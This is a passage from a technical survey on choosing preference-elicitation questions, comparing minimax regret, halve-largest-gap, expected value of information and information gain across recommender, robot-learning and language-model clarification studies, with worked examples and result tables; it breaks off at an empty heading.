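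In this version, the current-solution strategy selects the parameter with the widest range among those that affect the recommended option or the adversary's reply. The *halve-largest-gap* strategy selects the parameter with the widest range anywhere in the utility function, so it reduces uncertainty evenly, whether or not it matters to the decision.

The halve largest gap strategy has a theoretical guarantee. With n parameters, every n questions cut the largest remaining range at least in half, and the ranges put a limit on regret. But the guarantee is weak in practice, because reducing that limit a hundredfold for the car-rental problem, which has 150 parameters, would take roughly 1,000 questions.

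In the car-rental problem, the current-solution strategy reduced worst-case regret to almost zero within 160 questions on average. The halve-largest-gap strategy did much worse because its questions were about combinations of features that no available car had. In a real-estate problem, the current-solution strategy reduced worst-case regret from 40% of the best option's utility to under 5% in about 120 questions. On small problems, it also did nearly as well as a far slower strategy that calculates the average effect of every candidate question.

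The calculations took an average of 83 seconds per question for the car-rental problem, which is too long to keep a customer waiting. Stopping the calculation after five seconds produced questions that were virtually as good. A simpler strategy took a tenth of a second and worked almost as well. It asks about the options with the highest best-case and worst-case utilities, so it doesn't need to calculate minimax regret to choose a question.

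*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives the clearest evidence that a system can make good decisions while knowing little about the user. A Markov decision process models repeated decisions in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new situation with some probability. Regan and Boutilier generated 20 of these processes at random, each with 10 situations and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards to ask about.

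The current solution strategy reduced regret faster than halve largest gap, even though it left the ranges much wider. By the end of the questioning, their total width was 67.8% of its initial value with current solution and 15.6% with halve largest gap. Current solution reached a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It used no questions on most of the rewards and up to eight on a few that mattered a lot.

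The pattern was similar in a more realistic problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, which had 900 combinations of situation and action. The current solution strategy reduced regret almost to zero after about 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. A version based on maximin reduced regret more slowly, and its questions covered about 68% of them.

### Getting stuck

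The rule I used for the hotels, asking the question with the best worst case, works poorly on bigger problems. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003) compared it with two other rules and with random questions, but didn't test current solution or halve largest gap. One of the test problems was a simulated auction with three goods and 27 possible bidding decisions, where regret could range from 0 to 1.

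The worst-case rule got stuck after at most five questions, with an average worst-case regret of 0.8, because every remaining question had at least one possible answer that wouldn't improve the guarantee. The rule gives such a question a score of zero, even though it can still be worth asking because the other answer might help a lot.

The second rule takes a simple average of the improvement from each answer. It also got stuck, because it gives equal weight to answers the user can't give. Suppose a parameter is already known to be at most 0.7. If the system asks whether it is above 0.7, a yes would help a lot, but the user can only say no. Because the rule counts both answers equally, the system may ask this question, gain no information, and ask it again. After 40 questions, worst-case regret was still 0.18, higher than with random questions.

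The third rule weights each answer by its probability. With this rule, worst-case regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. The simulated users' actual losses were much smaller than the worst-case regret and close to zero within 20 questions.

Probabilities can be useful even in a method designed to work without them. Wang and Boutilier use them only to choose questions, and still use minimax regret to make the recommendation. If the probabilities are wrong, the system may need to ask more questions, but the guarantee still holds. In a flight-booking problem where the system had roughly accurate probabilities, it found the best itinerary within four questions in every run.

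All these tests of minimax regret used simulated users who never made mistakes. With strict limits on W, a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the user's true utility function.

### Regret in robot learning

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) applies the idea to the robot problems from the previous section. It starts from the fact that different weights can produce the same behaviour, even for a car that can steer and accelerate by any amount.

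In a simulated driving task, the best paths for 3,000 random sets of preference weights were nearly all of a few kinds, even though the weights differed from the user's true weights by widely varying amounts. Learning the weights more precisely therefore often makes no difference to how the car drives.

They therefore distinguish two ways of measuring how well the system has learned. *Weight error* depends on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones:

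weight error = ½ × (1 − cosine of the angle)

*Path error* is how much worse the chosen path is than the best one, judged by the user's true weights:

path error = (cost of chosen path / cost of best path) − 1

Users care about the second. Nobody riding in the car knows or minds what numbers its planner uses.

To choose a question, the system considers pairs of possible sets of weights. Say that path P is best under one set and path Q is best under the other. The *symmetric regret* of the pair is the regret of choosing P if Q's weights are the true ones, plus the regret of choosing Q if P's weights are the true ones. Wilde and colleagues measure each regret as a ratio of costs instead of a difference. They multiply the sum by the probability of each set of weights, so that the system doesn't waste questions on unlikely weights. The system then asks about the pair with the highest result.

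Unlike the methods with strict limits, this one allows for mistaken answers. It assumes that people answer correctly 85% of the time, so an answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. The simulated users answered according to the logistic model.

Wilde and colleagues compared their method with the information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues in three tasks. Two involved driving near another car, one with four features and one with several more. In the third, a mobile robot crossed a site with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid, so the system had 19 weights to learn. The system asked 10 questions in each run.

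| Task | Path error | Weight error | Chance of a correct answer, regret | Chance of a correct answer, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | Similar overall | Lower with information gain | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Driving, more features | Lower with regret | Little progress with either | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Crossing a site | Much lower with regret | Equally poor | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the simple driving task, the regret method found good paths sooner, but information gain was slightly ahead by the last two questions. Information gain also learned the weights more accurately, but this didn't make the car drive any better.

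The difference was clearer in the other two tasks. In the driving task with more features, the regret method's typical path error was close to zero after eight questions. Information gain improved little after the sixth question, and its median error was still about 0.05 after the tenth. In the site-crossing task, the regret method found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. With information gain, the median error reached zero after eight questions, but large errors in some runs kept the average at about 0.15.

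Wilde and colleagues found that the driving comparison was not skewed by the paths each method could choose from. The regret method chose among paths that were each optimal for some set of weights, while information gain chose among random paths, but giving information gain the optimal paths made no difference. For the site, random paths worked so badly that the researchers gave both methods the same optimal paths.

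They also tested whether a system that does well in one situation will do well in another, a worry Lindner and colleagues raised about learning only what matters for the current task. For the simple driving task, they moved the other car to five new starting positions. Path error in the original situation predicted path error in the new ones well, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation for weight error was only 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

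Neither measure predicted anything for the site. A robot that has learned how to get from one place to another may have learned nothing about the areas it would cross on a different trip. So the regret method's focus on the decision seems fairly safe when the same features matter everywhere, but risky when different features matter in each new situation.

### Are high-regret questions easy?

Wilde and colleagues argue that their method produces easy questions even though it isn't designed to. The paths in a pair with high regret differ a lot in cost, so people should be able to tell which they prefer. The table seems to support this, especially for the simple driving task, where simulated users had a 94% chance of answering correctly with the regret method and an 84% chance with information gain.

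But this regret is hypothetical. It measures how bad P would be for someone whose favourite is Q, and how bad Q would be for someone whose favourite is P, and the actual user may be neither of these people. Hotels A and B have by far the highest symmetric regret of the three pairs. Measured by differences in utility, it is 10 each way, or 20 in total, while the total for A and C is at most 6. Yet a guest with a w of 0.5 likes A and B equally.

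The argument does hold on average. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and guests answer by the logistic formula with γ = 1, they name the better hotel 93% of the time when choosing between A and B, and 86% of the time when choosing between A and C. But for the tenth of guests with w between 0.45 and 0.55, the figure for A and B is at most 73%, and it falls to 50% at w = 0.5. An average of 94% can likewise include a minority who are more or less guessing.

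In the driving task, the average chance of a correct answer with the regret method dipped at the fourth, eighth and tenth questions, when the simulated user found the two paths almost equally good. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the system had nearly finished learning by then. If so, the dips are harmless, and the system could have stopped asking once the remaining regret was small.

The chance of a correct answer could also dip for another reason. As with the hotels, two paths can be very different, with a lot at stake for some possible users, and still be equally good for this one. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how much regret was still possible when the dips occurred. The low errors at the end of the task favour Wilde and colleagues' explanation, but don't establish that it holds for every run.

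If the second explanation is sometimes right, letting people say "about equal" would help a lot. A guest who says that about A and B probably has a w close to 0.5, so the site should recommend C. Forcing her to pick A or B hides this information. Wilde and colleagues mention an equal-preference option as future work.

The bigger problem is that the users were simulated. Their reliability depended only on the utility gap, so a method that finds pairs with large gaps is bound to do well. Pairs with high hypothetical regret usually had large gaps for the simulated user too, but that is little evidence that a person would find it easy to compare two paths that differ in speed, comfort and distance from other cars at once. Bıyık and colleagues did ask people how easy their questions were. Wilde and colleagues say their method still needs a user study.

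### Regret with real users

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, note that people struggle to compare options with more than five or six attributes, so most of their questions involve only a few attributes and ask the user to assume that everything else stays the same. A few questions about complete options are enough to put the utilities of these small groups of attributes on a common scale.

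They tried this on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. Most of their strategies reduced worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even without questions about complete cars. The exception was a strategy that relied on simple comparisons. These worked very well for about the first ten questions, but after that the system needed questions about gambles, which are harder to answer. The users were again simulated.

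Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested regret-based elicitation with 40 users in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*. UTPREF helps students find rental accommodation. It keeps an incomplete model of each user's preferences and makes recommendations by minimax regret.

The study examined how well the system finds good places to live, whether users understand and accept minimax regret, and whether questions that follow the theory strictly give a more accurate picture of what people want. The second issue matters because a recommendation can look odd, such as offering hotel B to someone who has just chosen C. Good results on all three would still not test Wilde and colleagues' claim, since people can end up with a good flat after answering questions they found hard. A direct test would have people answer both high-regret and low-regret comparisons,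 rate the difficulty of each, and answer some again later to see whether their answers changed.

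## Choosing questions by the expected value of the answer

Minimax regret guards against the worst case, however unlikely it is. If a system's probabilities are reliable, it can instead calculate how much the answer to a question would improve its recommendation on average. This average improvement is the question's *expected value of information*, or EVOI. The idea comes from decision theory, where Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set it out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

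### What an answer is worth

Without an answer, the system recommends the option with the highest expected utility, meaning its average utility under the current belief. With an answer, it updates the belief first and then recommends whatever is best on average. EVOI is the expected difference:

EVOI = Σ P(answer) × max EU(option, given the answer) − max EU(option)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and each "max" picks the best available option.

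For flats A and B, with w equally likely to be 5 or 25, each flat has an expected utility of −2,100, so that is the best the system can do without asking. If the user never makes mistakes, an answer of "A" means that w is 5 and flat A scores −1,700, while "B" means that w is 25 and flat B scores −2,300. The average is −2,000, so the question is worth €100 a month. That is half the €200 gap between the flats, because a coin toss would pick the right flat half the time. If she answers by the logistic model with γ = 0.01, she names the better flat 88% of the time, and the question is worth €76 a month.

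EVOI is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer and keep its original recommendation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The system's belief after an answer, averaged over the possible answers, equals its belief beforehand. Any fixed recommendation therefore has the same expected utility whether or not the system asks, and being free to change the recommendation cannot lower it. If no possible answer would change the recommendation, the EVOI is zero, however much the answer reveals about the person.

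This guarantee holds only on average. At 88% reliability, 12% of users name the wrong flat and receive it as their recommendation. The guarantee also requires the system's beliefs and response model to be correct. If either is wrong, the system can calculate a positive expected gain for a question that makes its recommendations worse.

EVOI is measured in the same units as utility, so the system can compare it directly with the inconvenience of answering. In the example of the three hotels, suppose w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without asking any questions, the site would recommend C, for an expected utility of 6. Asking "A or B?" raises that to 7.5. Knowing her w exactly would raise it to only 7.6, so a second question can add at most 0.1. If the inconvenience of answering outweighs that gain, the site should stop after one question, even though her worst-case regret is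 still 1.

### A ticket to the opera

In the hotel example, EVOI favours the same first question as worst-case regret. The next example separates EVOI from information gain.

Let w be how much a person likes opera, and suppose w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Option A is an opera ticket worth 10w to her. Option S, the safe alternative, is a meal worth 1 to everybody. The ticket is worth 5 on average, so the system would recommend it without asking.

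The system could ask whether she likes opera more than most people do, which amounts to asking whether w is above 0.5. The ticket is worth 7.5 on average if she says yes and 2.5 if she says no, and both beat the meal. Either answer halves the range of w, but the system would still recommend the ticket.

The system could also ask whether she would rather have the ticket or the meal. She prefers the meal only if her w is below 0.1, so the system can predict her answer with 90% confidence and learns less from it. But a tenth of users will choose the meal, and they gain 0.5 on average by getting it instead of the ticket.

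| Question | Information gain | EVOI | Worst-case regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 |
| "Is w above 0.5?" | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| "A or S?" | 0.47 bits | 0.05 | 0 |

All three columns assume that she answers without mistakes. A system that maximises information gain would ask the useless question, while one that uses regret or EVOI would choose the other. Asking that other question cuts the worst-case regret from 1 to 0, which sounds like complete success, but its EVOI is only 0.05, a gain of one per cent on a ticket worth 5. If the question annoys her even slightly, the system would do better to book the opera without asking.

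### Wide gaps and narrow ones

When there are two options, the EVOI of a reliable comparison is the chance that the current recommendation is wrong, multiplied by the average loss when it is. Suppose the system's belief about the utility gap follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, its spread. Learning the exact gap would then be worth:

value of perfect information = s · φ(m/s) − |m| · Φ(−|m|/s)

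Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve that lies below that point. No question about this choice can be worth more than this amount, and a comparison that she answers without mistakes is worth exactly this amount, because the choice depends only on which option is better.

| Mean gap (m) | Spread (s) | Chance that the current choice is wrong | Average loss when it is wrong | Value of perfect information | Information gain from a comparison |
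|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1 bit |
| 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1 bit |
| 20 | 10 | 2.3% | 3.7 | 0.08 | 0.16 bits |

In the first row, the two options have the same expected value, but the difference between them has a wide spread. The system gives each option an even chance of being better, and a wrong choice would leave her much worse off. In the second row, the chances are also even, but the options are almost certainly close in value, so a wrong choice would hardly matter. Asking which option is better gives the same information gain for both pairs, but the answer is worth a hundred times more for the first. Even the third pair, where the system gives one option a 98% chance of being better, is more worth asking about than the second.

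So EVOI favours pairs that are tied in expectation but whose true gap is very uncertain, and it passes over pairs that the system already knows are nearly tied. The objection that close comparisons hardly matter therefore mostly doesn't apply to a system that chooses questions this way. The system can still ask about a pair that turns out to be nearly tied for a particular user. In the first row, about 8% of users have a true gap smaller than 1, and the system can't tell beforehand who they are.

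The formula also assumes that the answer matters only for the choice between those two options. When there are other options, asking about two near-copies can still help the system choose. Suppose the user can rent flat A, flat B or flat C, the near-copy of A. Under the noiseless model, her answer to "A or C?" reveals whether her w is 5 or 25, and therefore whether A or B is better for her. The question's EVOI is €95 a month, the same as that of "A or B?" Under the logistic model with γ = 0.01, its EVOI falls to about €2, and that of "A or B?" to about €71. Choosing questions by EVOI therefore reliably avoids trivial comparisons only if the response model allows for the mistakes people make on them.

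### Good recommendations make good questions

Finding the question with the highest EVOI takes a lot of computing. For each pair of flats, the system has to update its belief for both possible answers and search all the listings for the best flat after each one. With the 1,561 Munich listings, that means computing about 3.8 billion expected utilities to choose a single question. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) called the calculation "usually computationally prohibitive" and found a shortcut for questions that ask the user to pick her favourite from a set.

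Suppose the system shows her two flats and lets her rent whichever she prefers. The pair's value as a recommendation is the average utility of the flat she picks. The system can also treat her pick as an answer and use it to search all the listings again. The pair's value as a question is the average utility of the flat it then finds, which is at least as high because the system could still recommend the one she picked.

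Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, for the next question, the best set of a given size to recommend is also a best set of that size to ask about. A shop deciding which two products to show a customer next therefore doesn't have to choose between showing what she will probably like and learning about her tastes.

The proof is simple if she makes no mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the system would recommend one flat after each. If she instead chooses between those two flats herself, she does at least as well as she would by answering the question, because she can always take the flat that her answer would have led to. So every question has a matching pair of flats that, offered as a recommendation, is worth at least as much as the question, and no question is worth more than the best such pair.

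This argument holds even if the original question is about hypothetical flats. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the system therefore never needs to ask about hypothetical options, a practice that behavioural researchers often criticise. The same reasoning covers yes-or-no questions about a parameter, such as whether w is above 0.5.

An example with four laptops illustrates the theorem. Half the customers are video editors who care only about processor speed, and the other half are business travellers who care only about battery life.

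| Laptop | Battery life | Processor speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

A shop that shows the two laptops with the highest expected utility will show 2 and 3, and the customer's pick will be worth 0.6. If it shows 1 and 4, her pick will be worth 1, because each type of customer finds a laptop that is perfect for her.

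If the customer makes no mistakes, her choice between any two laptops, even 2 and 3, reveals her type, so every pair has an EVOI of 0.45. This is the near-copy problem again, and the theorem suggests a partial solution, which is to score pairs by their value as recommendations. The system will then ask about laptops 1 and 4, where the gap is 0.95 for every customer, rather than 2 and 3, where it is 0.1. That question has the highest possible EVOI, and customers can probably answer it more easily.

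The equivalence also holds exactly if she makes mistakes at a constant rate, as long as the system may show fewer options than the maximum. Under the logistic model it holds only approximately. The best pair to recommend can have a lower EVOI than the best question, by at most 0.28/γ. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five products whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 10, the same pair was the best to recommend and the best to ask about. With γ = 1, a customer would pick the worse product 27% of the time even if the two utilities differed by the maximum of 1. In that case, the best pair to recommend had an EVOI of 0.005, and the best question had an EVOI of 0.020.

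### Query iteration

The proof also gives a fast way to find good questions, which Viappiani and Boutilier call *query iteration*. The system starts with any set of options and computes what it would recommend after each possible answer. Those recommendations become the new set, and the system repeats the process until the set stops improving.

For the hotels, it might start with "C or A?" If the guest says "A", the site would recommend A. If she says "C", her w is between 0 and 0.6, and B has the highest expected utility. The new question is therefore "A or B?" The site would now recommend whichever hotel she names, so the process stops. One round has raised the EVOI from 1.4 to 1.5, the highest any single question can reach here.

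Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, reported how long the different methods took on two sets of products:

| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the EVOI of every possible set | 30 minutes | 2 weeks |
| Calculate the recommendation value of every possible set | 7 minutes | 2 days |
| Build a set by adding one option at a time | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
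| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

The third method always adds the option that most improves the set. If the user makes no mistakes, it guarantees a pair worth at least 75% as much as the best possible pair. In the laptop example, it would start with laptop 2 or laptop 3, because they have the highest expected utility, and end with a pair worth 0.8, while the best pair is worth 1. Query iteration finds the best pair in that example from any starting pair, but it has no comparable guarantee. It can also shrink the set to a single option, which leaves nothing to ask. To avoid this, the system can start with its current recommendation and add an option that would be better under a utility function drawn at random from its belief.

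This makes EVOI practical for an online shop with hundreds of products. The products in each question are also good recommendations, so the customer can stop whenever she sees one she likes.

### Settings instead of products

In some systems, the designer can vary each setting continuously instead of choosing from a list of options. For example, a person wearing a robotic exoskeleton can try two ways of walking and say which is more comfortable. Using such comparisons to search for the best settings is called *preferential Bayesian optimisation*. It usually represents the utility function by a Gaussian process, a model that assumes similar settings have similar utilities but doesn't need a formula with fixed weights.

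Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extended the theorem to this setting. Their method shows the user the q options that maximise:

expected utility of the best option = E[max(u(x₁), …, u(x_q))]

This is the set's value as a recommendation to a user who makes no mistakes. If the user does answer without mistakes, the set that maximizes this value also has the highest EVOI. If she answers according to the logistic model, that set's EVOI is below the highest possible by at most a fixed amount, as in Viappiani and Boutilier's result.

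The researchers compared qEUBO with five alternatives on six simulated problems with four to seven settings each. Three were standard mathematical test functions. The others used real data on car cabs, sushi and a computer animation of fire. In the fire data, people had judged which of two versions looked more like fire. After some random comparisons, each method chose 150 more. With two options per question, qEUBO found the best results on every problem except the car cab. It did even better with four options per question.

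One alternative to qEUBO chose questions by information gain about which option is best, a more decision-focused target than the whole utility function. qEUBO still outperformed it and was faster, taking 7 to 12 seconds per question compared with 13 to 25. However, the simulated users answered over 150 questions each, so the results may not carry over to a person who will answer ten.

Another alternative, qEI, gives high scores to options likely to improve on the best one found so far. Once the system knows that option's value well, qEI leaves it out of questions, because showing it again wouldn't be an improvement. But the user never states her utilities, so the system can learn whether a new option is better only by having her compare it with the old one. Astudillo and colleagues prove that qEI can leave a permanent loss for this reason. They also prove that the expected loss with qEUBO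 shrinks to zero under certain conditions. For users who follow the logistic model, this proof assumes a minimum utility gap between every two options, so it doesn't cover exact ties.

### Looking one question ahead

All these methods score the next question as if it were the last. That can make a useful line of questioning look worthless.

Suppose a travel site offers two holidays. A cycling and camping trip is worth 10 to people who like both activities and nothing to anyone else. A hotel stay is worth 6 to everybody. The site assigns a 50% chance to the user liking cycling and, independently, a 50% chance to her liking camping. The trip is worth 2.5 on average, so the site recommends the hotel.

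If the site asks whether she likes cycling and she says yes, the trip's expected utility rises to 5, which is still less than 6. The question therefore has an EVOI of zero, and so does the one about camping. Together the two questions have an EVOI of 1, because a quarter of users like both activities and would gain 4 by taking the trip. A site that looks only one question ahead has no reason to ask either.

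Information gain doesn't have this problem. Each of the two questions gives one bit, so the site would ask both. More generally, if an answer carries no information about her utility function, its probability is the same whatever her preferences are. Combining it with other answers won't help either, assuming her answers are independent once her utility function is fixed. A question with zero EVOI, by contrast, can be the first step towards a better decision.

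The opera example has the same problem if the system can ask only whether w is above the midpoint of its remaining range. After one "no", the ticket is worth 2.5 on average, and after two it is worth 1.25. Only a third "no" brings it below the value of the meal. The first question therefore has an EVOI of zero, and a one-step system never reaches the third.

Comparisons of complete options largely avoid the problem, because the site can ask whether she would rather have the cycling trip or the hotel, and that single question is worth 1. If she makes no mistakes, comparing the current recommendation with anything that might suit her better always has a positive EVOI. But questions about a few attributes at a time are usually easier to answer, and a one-step system is more likely to undervalue them.

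The same problem arises with complete options if the user can make mistakes. If she names the wrong option 10% of the time, "ticket or meal?" has an EVOI of zero. When she says "meal", she is as likely to have made a mistake as to prefer the meal, and the ticket is still worth 3 on average. Three such answers in a row would justify switching to the meal, if the mistakes are independent. In Viappiani and Boutilier's example with five products, half of the ten possible pairs had an EVOI of zero at γ = 1.

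A system could plan several questions ahead, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. Looking one step ahead is feasible even for large problems. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, split the utility function into parts that each depend on a few attributes, which let them calculate one-step EVOI fast enough for a live conversation about a product with 26 attributes. When every question has a one-step EVOI of zero, the system might fall back on information gain, though it would then need another rule for when to stop.

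### Assistants that can ask or act

Recent work applies EVOI to assistants built on language models, which often receive vague requests and have to decide whether to ask what the user means. REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, needs no training beyond that of the language model it uses.

In the first test, users ask ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. REVOIR lists five things the user might mean and has the language model score how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five clarifying questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it simulates the user's answer, updates its belief about what the user means, drafts a final response and estimates how well that response would serve the user. It subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks the best question only if doing so scores higher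 than responding immediately.

REVOIR also accounts for what happens after it responds. If the user can correct a wrong response, responding is another way to get information, and it may take less of her time than a question would.

The researchers also built REIGN, which works the same way but optimizes for certainty about what the user means instead of a good response, so comparing the two systems isolates the effect of the objective. Information gain is thus a special case of EVOI in which the only reward is being certain. The table shows the results with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the message budget at which each system gave its best responses. Another language model graded the responses from 0 to 1.

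| System | Questions, if the first response is final | Grade | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond without asking | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| REIGN | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |

The two systems' best responses were about equally good, with REVOIR slightly ahead when the first response was final and REIGN slightly ahead when users could correct it. They differed more clearly in how many questions they asked. With the largest budget, REIGN asked about nine questions, and its responses were no better than with five. When users could make corrections, REVOIR, unlike REIGN, relied on them and asked fewer questions. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a simpler method, which also asks until it is certain, needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR to get similar grades.

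When the first response was final, REVOIR with the small model scored lower than a method that drafts 20 possible next steps, takes a majority vote on whether to ask and then picks the best draft. That method scored 0.564 but used more than three times as much text. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also did better when it reasoned and then responded directly than when any of the systems used it to ask questions. It tended to list the actors from every version of a film, and the grading didn't penalise length. This gave the user a recommendation set from which she could pick the answer she wanted. That works well for the names of four actors, but not for a task like cooking breakfast, where the assistant has to choose one option.

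The second test was closer to that situation. A simulated household assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also satisfied about six percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. The result shows that REVOIR asks better questions than several other systems, but the test didn't include REIGN, so it doesn't show that EVOI beats information gain.

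Language models simulated the users in both tests. To check the first test, the researchers had people read finished conversations and say whether the last response would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. When people preferred one of two responses, that response also got the better automatic grade in 41 of 57 cases. These checks support the grading, but the people didn't answer REVOIR's questions, so the checks don't show how easy those questions are to answer.

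REVOIR also lacks the guarantee that asking can't hurt on average. The guarantee assumes that the system chooses the best response from the same set before and after it asks. In the first test, REVOIR drafted only one response each time, so the draft it wrote after a clarification could be worse than the one it would have given without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that asking still helps if the expected benefit of the answer is larger than the likely error in drafting.

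*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler version of the same idea. Its assistant estimates the EVOI of each candidate question, subtracts a fixed penalty, and asks the highest-scoring question if its score is positive. The paper tests the assistant on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping, again with simulated users.

In the guessing game, the assistant had to identify either one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. A system that stops at a fixed level of confidence uses the same threshold for both tasks. The EVOI system kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the confidence rule would have stopped, because a wrong diagnosis would forfeit ten times as much reward as a wrong animal guess.

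Dong and colleagues compared their method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and stopping at a confidence threshold. They didn't compare it with information gain. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned some of the alternatives for each task and cost. The table shows the total reward in the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

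| Cost per question | EVOI | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

A system that asks only when the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking shouldn't do worse, on average, than one that never asks. The system in the last row did, so it probably overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were highest.

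Both systems also use a crude measure of the effort a question demands from the user. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, and in the test with factual questions REVOIR bases the penalty on the number of words. Neither penalty accounts for how hard a question is to answer, so a question that makes someone weigh her commute against her rent is penalized no more than a question of the same length about which film she meant.

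## Are mistakes on near ties cheap?

All the rules described so far can lead a system to ask about two options that turn out to be nearly tied for the user, and she will often answer such a question wrongly. According to a popular argument, these mistakes are harmless:

1. A person who gets the worse of two options loses exactly the utility gap between them.
2. People name the worse option mostly when the gap is small.
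3. The system uses the answer only to choose between those two options, or to make other choices with similar stakes.

It follows that the mistakes people make cost them little, and that a rule for choosing questions by their cost can ignore near ties.

The argument is about true gaps, so it doesn't cover pairs that tie only in expectation. Assume for now that people err mostly on small gaps, as in the logistic model. We still need to check how much utility a wrong choice loses and how far the effects of a wrong answer spread.

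### The cost of one wrong choice

If a user gets an option worth 7 to her when she could have had one worth 9, she loses 2. This is true by definition. Her expected loss from choosing for herself is the gap multiplied by the chance that she picks the worse option. Under the logistic model, that gives:

expected loss = gap / (1 + exp(γ · gap))

As the gap grows, a mistake becomes less likely but more expensive. The table shows the result for γ = 1.

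| Gap | Chance of picking the worse option | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

Mistakes on near ties therefore cause little expected loss, and so do mistakes on very unequal pairs, because people rarely make them. The expected loss is largest at intermediate gaps. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero puts the peak where exp(−γ · gap) = γ · gap − 1, which is at a gap of about 1.28/γ, and the expected loss there is about 0.28/γ. The limit in Viappiani and Boutilier's result for logistic mistakes comes from this maximum, which rises slowly as the user chooses from more options. Astudillo and colleagues' formula gives 0.46/γ for three options, 0.60/γ for four and 1.10/γ for ten.

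For the flat-hunter with γ = 0.01 per euro, mistakes cost the most on average, €28 a month, when two flats differ in value to her by €128 a month. A gap of €10 costs her about €5 on average, although she is close to guessing. The €200 gap between flats A and B costs her €24 on average.

These losses are small only relative to 1/γ. If she answers carelessly, or the listings are confusing, γ might be 0.001. The expected loss is then largest when the gap is about €1,280 a month, which is not a near tie, and that loss is about €280 a month. To claim that mistakes cause little loss, a designer needs to know how consistently people answer, measured in euros or whatever else matters to them.

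### After many answers

A system can reduce the loss by collecting several answers about the same pair. Suppose each answer works like a measurement of the gap with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and the errors are independent. The chance that the average of n answers favours the wrong option is at most exp(−n · gap²/2), so:

expected loss ≤ gap · exp(−n · gap²/2)

The right-hand side is largest when the gap is 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 answers and 0.01 after 10,000. With more answers, this worst gap is closer to zero, so a mistake there loses less.

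This is a well-known problem in *ranking and selection*, the study of how to pick the best of several alternatives from noisy measurements such as computer simulations or clinical trials. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, work out the exact expected loss for normally distributed errors. The loss peaks at 0.17/√n when the gap is 0.75/√n, where the chance of a mistake is 22.6%. The simpler formula overestimates the loss but has the right shape. In the logistic model, the chance of a mistake at the gap with the largest expected loss is also about 22%.

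Few pairs will have exactly the worst gap, so the average loss is lower than the worst loss. If the true gaps are widely spread, the range of gaps where mistakes are likely narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, and the loss within that range shrinks at the same rate. A hundred times as many answers then cut the worst loss by a factor of 10 and the average loss by a factor of about 100.

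### How small is too small to matter?

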